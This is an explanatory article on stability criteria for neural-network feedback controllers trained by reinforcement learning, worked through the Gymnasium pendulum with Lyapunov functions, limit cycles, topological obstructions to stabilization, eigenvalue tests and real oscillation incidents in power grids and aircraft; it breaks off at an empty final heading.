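# Stability as a safety criterion for learned feedback controllers

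## Feedback loops, equilibria and periodic orbits

A feedback controller is a rule that repeatedly reads measurements from a machine and sends commands to its motors so that the machine does what its designers want. Thermostats and cruise control are everyday examples. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote these rules themselves, but a learned feedback controller gets its rule from training. The rule is usually a neural network that a reinforcement learning algorithm has adjusted until it scores well in simulation. The score is usually an average over many test runs, so it can be high even if the machine circles or drifts endlessly from some starting positions. Stability theory, the mathematics of where a moving system ends up, allows a stricter test, in which engineers specify the state or motion the system should settle into and then determine which starting states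 lead there.

### The closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, in enough detail that the state and the coming actions determine what happens next. The action u is the command to the motor. Engineers call the machine the plant. The rule π that turns a state into an action is the controller, or policy. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site of a control textbook, defines a closed loop as systems interconnected in a cycle. Here, the plant's state goes into the controller, and the controller's action goes back into the plant.

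In continuous time the plant obeys x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of the state. Putting the controller in place of u gives the closed loop:

x' = f(x, π(x))

A simulator, or a digital controller that acts at fixed intervals, moves in steps:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k))

In this second form, f gives the next state rather than a rate of change. In both forms, fixing the controller leaves no free input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

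Stability is a property of the network and the plant together, so inspecting the network alone cannot establish it. The same network can stabilize one plant and destabilize another. FBSwiki lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can make a stable system unstable if used badly.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

The running example is Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning. A rigid rod turns about a pivot at one end, a motor applies torque, and the controller has to swing the rod upright and keep it there. The state is the angle θ, measured from upright, and the angular speed ω = θ'. Angles that differ by a full turn count as the same position.

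For a rod of length 1 and mass 1, with gravity set to 10, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, give an equation of motion that reduces to

θ'' = 15 sin θ + 3u

The first term is gravity, which pulls the rod away from upright. The second is the motor. The simulator clips the torque to |u| ≤ 2 and the speed to |ω| ≤ 8. A tutorial from the machine-learning library PyTorch writes out the update for one time step h, which in this task is 0.05 seconds:

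ω_{k+1} = ω_k + h (15 sin θ_k + 3u_k)
θ_{k+1} = θ_k + h ω_{k+1}

So a rod at rest 0.1 radians from upright, with the motor off, begins to fall, and after one step it has a speed of about 0.075 and an angle of about 0.104. The second line uses the new speed, which makes this rule the semi-implicit Euler method. The explicit Euler method uses the old speed there, and this difference can change where the pendulum ends up.

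The torque limit makes the task hard. To hold the rod still at an angle θ, the motor must cancel gravity, so 15 sin θ + 3u = 0, or u = −5 sin θ. With |u| ≤ 2, this is possible only where |sin θ| ≤ 0.4, within about 23.6 degrees of upright or straight down. Pushing a hanging rod to one side at full torque does not get it to the top. The rod's momentum carries it past the balance point at 23.6 degrees, but it turns back at about 49 degrees from the bottom.

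The controller has to build up energy by swinging. Take

E = ½ω² + 15 cos θ

as the energy, in units that suit this equation. It is −15 when the rod hangs at rest and +15 when it stands at rest. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion makes the gravity terms cancel and leaves E' = 3uω. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, derives the same relation for a pendulum whose angle he measures from the bottom, and reads it as a recipe: torque in the direction of motion adds energy, and torque against the motion removes it. At full torque the motor adds at most 6 units per radian of travel. The rod needs 30, so it must travel at least 5 radians, and the direct way up is only π, about 3.14. At least one reversal is unavoidable for a rod that starts at rest at the bottom. The finished swing is also close to the speed limit, since a rod that coasts from the bottom to a stop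 at the top needs a speed of √60 ≈ 7.75 as it passes the bottom.

At each step the task pays a reward of

r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²)

with θ taken between −π and π. Gymnasium gives the extremes: 0 for a motionless upright rod with the motor off, and about −16.27 at worst. An episode starts from a random angle with a speed between −1 and 1, and it stops after 200 steps, or 10 seconds. The sum of its rewards is the return. A rod that hangs still for the whole episode has a return of about −1,974. Cyranka and colleagues trained a deep network on this task, and over 100 episodes its mean return was −149, with a standard deviation of 86. Much of that loss is the price of swinging up, which no controller can avoid, and the price depends on where the episode happens to start. The spread therefore says little about whether every episode ended well.

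### Equilibria and the ways they can be stable

An equilibrium is a state x* where the closed loop stays if it starts there. In continuous time this means f(x*, π(x*)) = 0, and in discrete time f(x*, π(x*)) = x*. The upright pendulum is an equilibrium only if the controller outputs exactly zero torque at θ = 0, ω = 0.

Being an equilibrium is a weak property. A pencil on its point has one. What matters in practice is what happens after a small push, and the basic definition here is Lyapunov stability. An equilibrium x* is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

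‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x*‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. For example, a hanging rod with the motor off and no friction might have a tolerance of 0.1, in radians for the angle and radians per second for the speed. Conservation of energy shows that δ = 0.025 is small enough, because the speed never exceeds four times the larger of the two starting deviations. The same factor of four works for any smaller tolerance, so the hanging position is Lyapunov stable. The upright position with the motor off is unstable, because any push, however small, makes the rod fall all the way round.

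The frictionless hanging rod keeps swinging near its rest position without settling there. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and nearby trajectories converge to it. Using the motor as a brake, with u = −bω for some b > 0, makes the hanging position asymptotically stable because each swing is smaller than the last.

It may seem that convergence alone should be enough, with no separate demand to stay close. Tedrake has a neat counterexample, and it is a controller that people actually use. Choose a target energy E_d and set

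u = −k ω (E − E_d), with k > 0

Since E' = 3uω, the energy error shrinks whenever the rod moves. With E_d = 15, the energy of the upright rest state, the rod swings higher and higher and then creeps up to the top. A slight push past the top makes it fall, go all the way round, and creep up again from the other side, so the upright state attracts the trajectory but is not Lyapunov stable. To fix this, Tedrake switches to a balancing controller near the top.

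The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to the target. When it is the whole state space, FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* calls the equilibrium globally asymptotically stable. Asymptotic stability alone guarantees only some region around the target, which may be tiny. For the upright pendulum, the torque limit affects the region's shape. A rod at rest 30 degrees from upright falls whatever the controller does, so that state belongs to the region only if the controller can swing the rod back up. A controller that balances well but has never learned to swing the rod up can therefore make the upright position asymptotically stable and still fail from most starting states.

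### Orbits and invariant sets

A trajectory can also settle into a repeating motion. A periodic orbit is a trajectory that returns exactly to its starting state and then repeats, so x(t + T) = x(t) for some period T > 0, or x_{k+n} = x_k in discrete time. In continuous time, it traces a closed loop in the space of states. For the pendulum, this loop can be a swing from side to side or repeated full rotations, which close the loop because angles a full turn apart are the same position.

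The frictionless rod with its motor off has a different periodic orbit for every energy, packed side by side. A nudge moves it from one to the next, and it stays on the new one. A limit cycle is an isolated periodic orbit, one with no others right beside it. The textbook case is the van der Pol oscillator,

q'' + μ(q² − 1)q' + q = 0, with μ > 0

where the middle term feeds energy in while |q| < 1 and drains it while |q| > 1. Small oscillations grow, large ones shrink, and both end on the same loop. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe that loop as a new kind of attractor, a stable oscillation in place of a fixed point, and give heartbeats as an example from nature.

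The ε and δ definition needs a small repair before it fits an orbit. Two trajectories on the same loop can be half a period apart forever, so the distance between them at a given time says nothing useful. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, therefore measures the distance from the current state to the nearest point of the orbit,

min over τ of ‖x(t) − x*(τ)‖

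and asks the old question about that. An orbit is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to the loop stay close to it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to the loop.

A set of states is forward invariant if trajectories never leave it once they are inside. Equilibria, which are single states, and periodic orbits are both forward invariant. So is the set of all states of the braked pendulum with energy below some chosen value, because the brake never adds energy. Forward invariance does not imply that trajectories converge or that the states in the set are desirable.

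### Lyapunov functions

Checking any of these definitions directly would mean following every trajectory for all time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov presented two methods that avoid this in his doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. He defended it in Moscow in October 1892, according to the University of St Andrews' *Aleksandr Mikhailovich Lyapunov*. The direct method tracks one well-chosen number as the state moves. The indirect method studies a linear approximation of the system near the equilibrium.

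The number comes from a Lyapunov function V. On some region around the equilibrium x*, it must satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else
V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 everywhere except at x*

In discrete time the second condition becomes V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x). If the conditions hold, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If V never increases but may stay constant, so that V' ≤ 0, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. According to lecture notes from Caltech, the method answers a question about trajectories over time by checking inequalities, without solving the differential equation, but it does not show how to find V.

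For the braked pendulum, a natural candidate is the energy, shifted so that it is zero when the rod hangs at rest. This gives V = ½ω² + 15(1 + cos θ), with V' = 3uω = −3bω². V never rises and cannot drop below zero, so it must level off. If it levelled off above zero, the rod would have to keep moving without losing energy, which the brake rules out, or sit still at an angle where gravity is pulling on it, which is impossible. The one exception is the upright rest state, where V = 30, and a start with V below 30 can never climb to it. Every such start therefore ends with the rod hanging still. If V fell strictly everywhere except at the target, the argument would not need the extra step of ruling out a level above zero, but here V' is zero for an instant at the end of each swing. Tedrake gives the general version, LaSalle's theorem, in which a bounded trajectory with V' ≤ 0 converges to the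 largest invariant set on which V' = 0.

### A stable orbit in the wrong place

These definitions don't depend on what the designer wanted. For example, if the swing-up controller's target energy is slightly wrong, 16 instead of 15, the rod passes the top at a speed of √2 ≈ 1.4 and goes round again. The controller's output is zero at energy 16, so the rod keeps turning, about once every 1.6 seconds.

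This rotation is asymptotically stable, as a Lyapunov-style argument proves. Let V = ½(E − 16)². Then V' = −3kω²(E − 16)², and a rod with energy above 15 is always moving, so V falls strictly until the energy is 16. Every start with energy between 15 and 17 converges to the rotation in whichever direction the rod is already turning. If someone tests the spinning rod's stability with a small push, it recovers and resumes spinning. A target energy that is too low also fails. With a target of 10, the rod settles just as reliably into a swing that turns back 48 degrees short of upright.

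Such an orbit lowers the return of an episode, but the effect can be hard to see in the mean. The rotation reduces the reward by about 4 units per step, which gives a return of roughly −800 over an episode. A controller that falls into the orbit from one start in fifty and averages −149 on the rest would have a mean return of −162. With a standard deviation near 86, the mean of 100 test episodes has a standard error of almost 9, so the difference between −149 and −162 could easily be mistaken for noise.

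Learned controllers do have orbits like this. Cyranka and colleagues tested a one-line formula that Landajuela and colleagues had derived with reinforcement learning. In the simulator used for training, the formula's mean return was −150, nearly the same as the deep network's, and all 100 simulated trajectories in their plot went to the upright state. They then switched the integration rule from semi-implicit to explicit Euler, keeping the formula and time step the same. Some trajectories no longer converged, and they found a periodic orbit in which the rod makes a full rotation every 28 steps and never settles at the top.

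## Choosing which kind of stability to require

The stability criterion has to come from the task, and someone has to choose it before testing starts. For example, a controller that spins a rod forever has failed if its task was to stand the rod upright, but succeeded if its task was to turn a shaft. Four requirements cover most tasks.

| The controller's job | Requirement | What it promises | What it leaves open |
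|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a state | Asymptotic stability with a stated region of attraction | Every start in the region converges to the state | Time to converge, overshoot, starts outside the region |
| Stay near a state | An ultimate bound | Every start in a stated region comes within a distance b and remains there | Motion inside that distance, which may never stop |
| Repeat a motion | Asymptotic stability of an orbit | Nearby trajectories converge to the loop | Timing along the loop, starts far from it |
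| Stay within limits | Forward invariance of the allowed set | Trajectories that start in the set never leave it | Whether they ever reach a goal |

The time to converge can matter as much as convergence itself. Close to upright, sin θ is nearly θ, and the balancing rule u = −10θ − 0.1ω turns the pendulum's equation into θ'' = −15θ − 0.3ω. The wobble dies away like e^(−0.15t), so after a 10-second episode it still has 22 percent of its original size. With 2.5 in place of 0.1, it shrinks about 42-fold every second. Both rules make the upright state asymptotically stable. Someone who cares about the difference can ask for exponential stability,

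‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ C e^(−λt) ‖x(0) − x*‖

where λ sets the rate and C limits the overshoot.

Exact convergence is often too much to ask of a real motor. Suppose the motor adds a constant unwanted torque of 0.1. The balancing rule then brings the rod to rest 0.02 radians from upright, a little over one degree. The upright state is no longer an equilibrium, so it can't be asymptotically stable, though most people would call the result a success. An ultimate bound b fits this case. It requires a time T such that

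‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ T

If b is at most ε and T is shorter than an episode, the bound also rules out persistent solutions, which are trajectories that stay more than ε from the target for a whole episode. Asymptotic stability with no time limit does not rule them out, because a trajectory can approach the target too slowly to come within ε of it before the episode ends.

For a walking robot, the target is a loop of states. If the loop is asymptotically stable, the effect of a small shove on the gait dies out, but the robot may stay half a step behind where it would have been. This delay is harmless if the robot walks alone, but not if it has to keep step with another machine. A later section covers Poincaré maps, the usual tool for checking such loops.

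Forward invariance, which engineers often prove with a barrier function, is only as useful as the chosen set. The whole state space is forward invariant under any controller, so the requirement can rule out a controller only once someone has specified which states are acceptable.

### Convergence and safety are separate requirements

A stable pendulum can still be unsafe. With the torque limited to 2, a rod hanging at rest can reach the top only if it first swings about 56 degrees up one side and then goes over on the other. After a smaller first swing, it cannot reach the point 23.6 degrees short of upright where the motor can hold its weight. If a glass shelf is placed in the rod's path, 45 degrees from the bottom, every swing-up from the bottom will break it. A controller trained without the shelf can still make the upright state asymptotically stable, with the hanging state in its region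 of attraction, and a Lyapunov function for this closed loop would keep decreasing as the rod went through the glass.

The swing-up controller whose target energy of 16 keeps the rod spinning is an example of the opposite case. It never pushes the energy above 16 from below, so the set of states with E ≤ 16 is forward invariant. The greatest speed in that set is √62, about 7.87, so trajectories that start there never exceed a speed limit of 8, even though the upright state is unstable.

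### Sustained oscillation as a hazard

Engineers treat even a bounded oscillation as a hazard because it can wear out parts, feed energy into whatever the machine is connected to, and grow when someone tries to correct it. Two well-documented events show how, though neither involved a learned controller. One control loop ran on fixed logic in a power station, and the other included a human pilot.

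On 11 January 2019 the output of a steam turbine in Florida began to pulse. *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a report by NERC, the corporation that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, traces the fault to a failed connection in a voltage measurement. The turbine's controller compared the steam power going in with the electrical power coming out, and the bad reading made the output look much too low. A real imbalance of that kind can make a turbine overspeed, so the controller shut the steam valves. Output dropped, the apparent imbalance vanished, and the valves reopened after a timer ran out. Because the reading was still wrong, the cycle repeated about every four seconds.

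The turbine's output swung by around 200 megawatts for about 18 minutes. The frequency of the swings was close to a natural frequency of the eastern grid, and power swings of about 50 megawatts appeared as far away as New England. The plant's operators faced many alarms but could not see the one that would have identified the active logic. The superintendent shut the turbine down by hand, and it took several hours to confirm the source. NERC recommended that turbine controls avoid timers with periods close to the grid's natural periods, and that designers consider shutting a unit down automatically when such a condition persists.

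An aircraft and its pilot also form a closed loop, and it can become unstable much faster. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes a January 1960 flight of an early T-38 trainer in which the automatic pitch stabilizer started a small oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the stabilizer off and tried to steady the aircraft himself. Within a cycle or so, the aircraft was oscillating 1.2 times a second with loads of ±5 g, which then grew to ±8 g, close to the design limits. It recovered when he stopped trying to control it.

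The council's committee classes such events as instabilities of a closed loop and attributes most of the severe ones to aircraft design. The T-38 had mechanical controls, but fly-by-wire, in which the stick sends electrical signals, can add to the problem. A fly-by-wire stick lacks the resistance that pilots feel in some older hydraulic controls when a control surface is already moving as fast as it can. Without that warning, the pilot may keep demanding a response that the aircraft can't deliver.

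Damping an oscillation can reduce another safety margin. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) that before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, grid operators successfully damped oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage, which was still within its operating range at that point. The blackout, a cascade of generators disconnecting because of high voltage, had several interacting causes, so the oscillations only partly explain it. Still, the operators' measures would have passed a test of damping alone, even though they reduced the voltage margin.

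### What no continuous controller can do

The most ambitious requirement for the pendulum is global asymptotic stability, which requires the rod to end upright from every starting state. No continuous controller can achieve this. A controller is continuous if small changes in the state produce small changes in the action, as they do for a neural network with the usual activation functions.

With the torque limit, the proof is short. Let

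a(θ) = 15 sin θ + 3π(θ, 0)

be the acceleration of a rod released at rest at angle θ. The motor contributes at most 6 in either direction. When the rod is horizontal on the right, a is therefore at least 9, and when it is horizontal on the left, a is at most −9. Because a is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between those two positions as θ passes through the bottom. A rod at rest at that angle stays there, so the closed loop has an equilibrium within 23.6 degrees of straight down, and that start never reaches the top.

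This argument applies to any deterministic continuous policy that receives the angle as a sine and a cosine, as Gymnasium supplies it, regardless of the reward, the training algorithm or the size of the network. It also holds in the simulator, because a state with zero speed and zero acceleration does not change under the update rule.

There are two more unwanted equilibria near the top, at least in continuous time. If the controller balances the rod, a rod released at rest slightly to the right must accelerate back towards upright. Beyond 23.6 degrees, gravity overpowers the motor and the rod accelerates away. So at some angle in between the acceleration is zero, and the same is true on the left. Training can move all of these equilibria and make them unstable, but it cannot remove them.

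A stronger motor removes the need for the two equilibria near the top, but some starting state still fails to converge to upright. The states of the pendulum form a cylinder, with angle measured around it and speed along it. The states in which the rod is at rest, one for each angle, form a loop around this cylinder. If every starting state converged to upright, following the trajectories from this loop together would shrink it to a point without breaking it or lifting it off the cylinder. That is impossible, just as a rubber band around a pipe cannot shrink to a point while staying on the pipe. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) uses a general form of this fact, in which an attracting set and its region of attraction have the same cohomology, roughly a record of their holes. A single point therefore cannot attract every state on the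 cylinder, because the cylinder has a hole and the point does not.

If the controller counts turns, treating θ = 0 and θ = 2π as different states, the cylinder unrolls into a plane, which has no hole, and a strong enough motor can bring every start to θ = 0. But if the rod has gone round once and is standing upright at θ = 2π, the controller will take it down and all the way back. Engineers call this unwinding. Bhat and Bernstein (2000) analysed it for rotating bodies such as satellites. According to *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* (2017), they also established that no continuous controller that depends only on the current state can make one orientation globally asymptotically stable. For rotating bodies, unwinding arises because the unit quaternion, a common description of orientation, assigns two sets of four numbers to each orientation. A controller that aims for only one of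 the two can start almost at the target and still turn the body through a large angle.

### Brockett's condition and its extensions

Some plants fail a more modest test, in which the target only has to attract states close to it. Roger Brockett published the classic result in 1983. If a continuously differentiable controller makes a state asymptotically stable, then the equation

f(x, u) = v

must have a solution (x, u) for every sufficiently small vector v. In other words, the plant must be able to produce a small velocity in every direction of its state space.

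This is because an asymptotically stable state is surrounded by a small sublevel set of a Lyapunov function, and the closed-loop velocity points inward everywhere on the set's boundary. It still points inward after we subtract a small enough constant vector v. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a continuous velocity field that points inward everywhere on the boundary of such a region must be zero somewhere inside it. At that point, f(x, π(x)) = v, as required.

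The pendulum passes. Its velocity is (ω, 15 sin θ + 3u), and any small vector (p, q) is available at θ = 0 with ω = p and u = q/3. So Brockett's condition is no obstacle to balancing the rod near the top, and the difficulty with the full circle is purely global. A standard example that fails is

x' = u₁, y' = u₂, z' = yu₁ − xu₂

To get the velocity (0, 0, δ), both inputs would have to be zero, but then z' is zero too. A suitable sequence of inputs can still steer this system anywhere. Kvalheim and Koditschek recount that this example refuted an often-repeated conjecture of the time, that a reasonable form of local controllability guarantees a stabilizing controller.

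Passing the test does not guarantee stability. Kvalheim and Koditschek give a two-variable system that meets Brockett's condition at the origin even though the origin is not asymptotically stable. Their stronger test detects the failure. They replace the constant v with a small velocity field that can vary from place to place, which they call an adversary, and the target state with any compact set whose Euler characteristic is not zero. If continuous feedback can stabilize the set, the plant must be able to match every sufficiently small adversary at some state near the set. For a shape cut into triangles, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. It is 1 for a point or a disk and 0 for a circle, and each hole punched in a disk lowers it by 1.

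The same reasoning gives a condition for safety. Kvalheim and Koditschek consider a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways. It must keep a camera pointed within 90 degrees of an experiment, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid n obstacles. The adversary is a slow sideways slide, which the robot cannot produce in any allowed state. The set of allowed states has Euler characteristic −n, which is nonzero if there is even one obstacle. In that case, no continuous controller that depends only on the state can keep the robot safe in their sense.

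The theorem's definition of "safe" is stricter than forward invariance because it requires a robot at the edge of the allowed set to move into the interior immediately. In this example, switching the motors off gives forward invariance, since a parked robot never leaves the allowed set, but it does not meet the stricter definition. The theorem rules out a controller that backs away from every edge, which an engineer would want if wind or sensor error could push the robot across.

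These tests give little information about periodic orbits. The 2021 conditions give none about limit cycles, because a circle has Euler characteristic zero. Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization*, removes the restriction on the Euler characteristic and constructs a system on a Möbius band whose central circle no continuous feedback can stabilize. However, the new test cannot distinguish an attracting orbit from a repelling one if the closed loop already runs round the circle in the same direction as some system known to be stable there.

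This leaves room to ask for a repeating motion where holding still is impossible. For the wheeled robot, Kvalheim (2023), in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, shows that if continuous feedback stabilizes a smooth, connected, compact set without edges, the set must be a circle or a torus. That excludes parking at a chosen position and heading, but it doesn't exclude driving round a loop. The pendulum offers a global version. With a motor strong enough to cancel gravity, the continuous rule

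u = −5 sin θ + (ω_d − ω)/3

gives ω' = ω_d − ω, and for any nonzero ω_d every start converges to a steady rotation at that speed. Spinning the rod from every start is possible with continuous feedback, and balancing it from every start is not.

### Jumps, memory and the states left over

These limits apply to controllers whose action varies continuously and depends only on the current state. Engineers can give up either property. A discontinuous controller can push a hanging rod to the right when it is at the bottom and to the left when it is very slightly away from the bottom. In 1997 Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that, under standard assumptions, if suitable inputs can steer a system to the target from every starting state, then some feedback law, possibly a discontinuous one, stabilizes the system there.

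Near a jump in the control law, sensor noise can move the measured state back and forth across the boundary, making the controller reverse its command again and again. According to *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017), a purely discontinuous rule for rigid bodies may chatter in this way under arbitrarily small noise.

A hybrid controller adds a memory, often a single bit, that records which way to turn. It changes the bit only after the state has gone clearly past the boundary, so small errors no longer reverse the direction. The survey *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) explains that a wider margin protects better against measurement noise but makes the body take the longer way round more often.

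A continuous network still faces the obstruction under sampling, where the controller reads the state at intervals and holds its action in between. Each step still takes nearby states to nearby states, so the rubber-band argument applies. Sampling does limit a discontinuous controller to one change of command per interval.

Many engineers keep the continuous controller and accept almost global asymptotic stability, in which convergence fails only from a set of starting states with zero volume. For orientations, *Quaternions and Attitude Representation* describes controllers that converge from everywhere in a three-dimensional space except a two-dimensional surface. A random starting state has zero probability of being exactly on that surface, but it can be close to it, and the controller may then take a long time to move away.

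The energy-based swing-up controller shows how long a system can stay near a leftover equilibrium. Even with the correct target energy of 15, the hanging rest state is a leftover equilibrium, because the torque −kω(E − 15) is zero whenever the rod is still. Near the bottom, E is about −15, so with a gentle gain of k = 0.01 the torque is about 0.3ω and small swings grow like e^(0.45t). Every tenfold reduction in the initial swing delays the rod by about 5 seconds. A rod that starts with swings of 0.01 radians reaches at most 0.9 radians in a 10-second episode, which leaves it more than 2 radians from upright.

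Under Gymnasium's random starts, roughly one episode in 10,000 begins that close to hanging rest, so a test of 100 episodes has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Each such start produces a persistent solution for the length of the episode, even if the rod would reach the top given more time. A requirement that a continuous controller can meet must therefore name the exceptional states, set a margin around them, and set a time limit for every start outside it.

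## Checking the controller at its target state

For a controller that has to hold a state, the test that needs the least computation checks only the behavior near that state. Lyapunov's indirect method finds the closed loop's actual equilibrium near the target, approximates the motion there with a linear system, and computes that system's eigenvalues. It needs no long simulations, and eigenvalues that indicate instability are enough to reject the controller.

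### From equilibrium to eigenvalues

A trained network rarely outputs exactly the right action at the target, so the closed loop usually comes to rest slightly away from it. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, therefore begin by using a root-finding algorithm to search near the target for the closed loop's actual equilibrium x̄. The distance from x̄ to the target is the equilibrium offset. If this offset exceeds the tolerance ε, the controller has missed its target, even if x̄ is stable.

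Close to x̄, the deviation e = x − x̄ approximately obeys e' = Ae, where

A = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x), evaluated at x̄

The first term is the plant's own response to a deviation, and the second is the controller's. Machine-learning libraries compute ∂π/∂x automatically.

Each eigenvalue λ of the matrix A describes a pattern of deviation that changes over time like e^(λt). The real part of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the frequency of oscillation. The target state x̄ is asymptotically stable if all the real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive. If the largest real part is exactly zero, as for the frictionless hanging rod with eigenvalues ±i√15, the linear system doesn't determine whether x̄ is stable. In discrete time, each step multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue, so asymptotic stability requires every eigenvalue to have modulus below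 one.

A network can closely imitate a good controller and still fail. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained networks to copy optimal controllers, including one for an unstable fluid-like equation with 64 state variables. Standard networks had to be highly accurate to pass even this local test. In a second problem, controlling a fixed-wing drone, one network followed the optimal trajectory closely, then suddenly lost stability and settled at the wrong steady state.

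### The test on a pendulum formula

The one-line pendulum controller of Landajuela and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

At rest, the pendulum's equation θ'' = 15 sin θ + 3u becomes

−6.24 sin θ − 40.17 tan θ + 0.81 = 0

For small angles this gives θ ≈ 0.81/46.41 ≈ 0.0175 radians, or one degree. The constant 0.27 causes the whole offset. Differentiating at that angle gives

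e'' ≈ −46.42e − 9.36e'

where e is now the error in the angle. The eigenvalues solve λ² + 9.36λ + 46.42 = 0, so they are −4.68 ± 4.95i. Both real parts are negative, and the controller passes.

The simulator's update rule leaves the equilibrium where it is but changes the eigenvalues. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the results are:

| Motion | Modulus per step | Error left after one second |
|---|---|---|
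| Exact continuous motion | 0.791 | 0.9 percent |
| Explicit Euler | 0.805 | 1.3 percent |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.729 | 0.2 percent |

The faster convergence under semi-implicit Euler comes from the simulator, so there is no reason to expect it from a real rod. It also does not hold at long time steps. The formula loses local stability at a step of about 0.155 seconds under semi-implicit Euler and about 0.20 seconds under explicit Euler.

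The formula passes the eigenvalue test comfortably under explicit Euler with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Yet Cyranka and colleagues proved that, with the same rule and time step, it also has a periodic orbit that never settles at the top. Both results hold because the eigenvalues describe the motion only in a neighbourhood of unspecified size around the equilibrium. Here that neighbourhood is small because, for a rod at rest, the formula's output exceeds the permitted torque of 2 once θ is below −0.084 or above 0.111 radians, and beyond those angles the linear equation no longer describes the motion.

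The same calculation can check a controller's unwanted equilibria. This formula has one about 0.024 radians from straight down, with eigenvalues 4.68 ± 3.47i. The positive real parts are desirable here because they mean that a rod disturbed slightly from this position swings away from it.

### Kinks and clipping

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network has no derivative where a unit switches between 0 and z, but in each region between these switches it is exactly a linear function plus a constant. Karg and Lucia (2020) use this in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* for linear plants with the target at zero. In the region that contains the target, the controller is u = Wx + b, and it stabilizes the target if b = 0 and the closed loop's eigenvalues have modulus below one. This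 holds only for trajectories that stay inside that region, which can be very small.

Clipping the action adds more kinks. Karg and Lucia show that a clip is equivalent to two extra ReLU layers. If the action at equilibrium is strictly inside its limits, the clip does not affect the eigenvalues. This is true of the pendulum formula, which holds the rod at one degree with a torque of only −0.087. If the action is beyond a limit, the clipped controller has zero slope, and A reduces to the plant's own response. For a rod held by full torque 23.6 degrees from upright, the eigenvalues are ±3.7, so the equilibrium is unstable. An analyst who differentiates the network's raw output without the clip may wrongly conclude that this equilibrium is stable.

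An equilibrium exactly on a kink is harder to judge, because it can be unstable even when the eigenvalues on both sides pass. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* (Carmona, Freire and colleagues, 2005) studies two linear pieces that join continuously along a boundary through the equilibrium. If both pieces are stable, the combined system is always stable with two state variables, but it can be unstable with three. A trajectory spirals inwards on each side, but towards a different plane, and after crossing both regions it can be farther from the equilibrium than when it started.

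Simpson (2016) shows in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* that, in discrete time, a fixed point on the boundary between two smooth pieces of a map can be asymptotically stable even if both pieces expand areas. Such a point can also be unstable even though almost every starting state converges to it.

Some controller designs guarantee that the equilibrium lies on a kink. In a ReLU network with no constant terms, every unit in the first layer switches at zero input. If zero input is also the target, all these kinks meet there, and the controller does not look linear at any scale around it.

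### Why learned controllers stop short of the target

A small offset barely lowers the reward, so training does little to remove it. Holding the rod at 0.0175 radians lowers the reward by about 0.0003 per step, or 0.06 over a whole episode, compared with an average return of about −150. The penalty is quadratic, so halving the offset removes three quarters of an already negligible penalty. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites earlier work in which quadratic rewards left notable errors of this kind. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, attribute these errors to the limited accuracy of the policy network and to finite training time.

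On a real machine, a controller can have an offset from its target that did not appear in simulation. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a drone controller that stayed consistently to one side of its reference in flight but had no such error in simulation.

Some controllers never bring the system to rest. For example, a very steep policy can act almost like a switch, applying a torque of +2 on one side of the target and −2 on the other. Each simulator step at full torque changes the rod's speed by 0.3 radians per second, so the controller keeps overshooting and correcting. If the root-finder locates an equilibrium but the eigenvalues show that it is unstable, a simulation started nearby can show whether the state leaves the area or settles into a small oscillation.

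Cyranka and colleagues proved that a deep network produces such an oscillation on the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it. At every moment of the orbit, the cart's speed, the pole's angle or the pole's angular speed exceeds 0.036 in the simulator's units. The network's mean return was still about 383, with a standard deviation of only 9. With a tolerance ε of 0.03, the oscillation counts as a persistent periodic orbit and therefore a failure, but it may be acceptable with a much looser tolerance.

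### Correcting the offset

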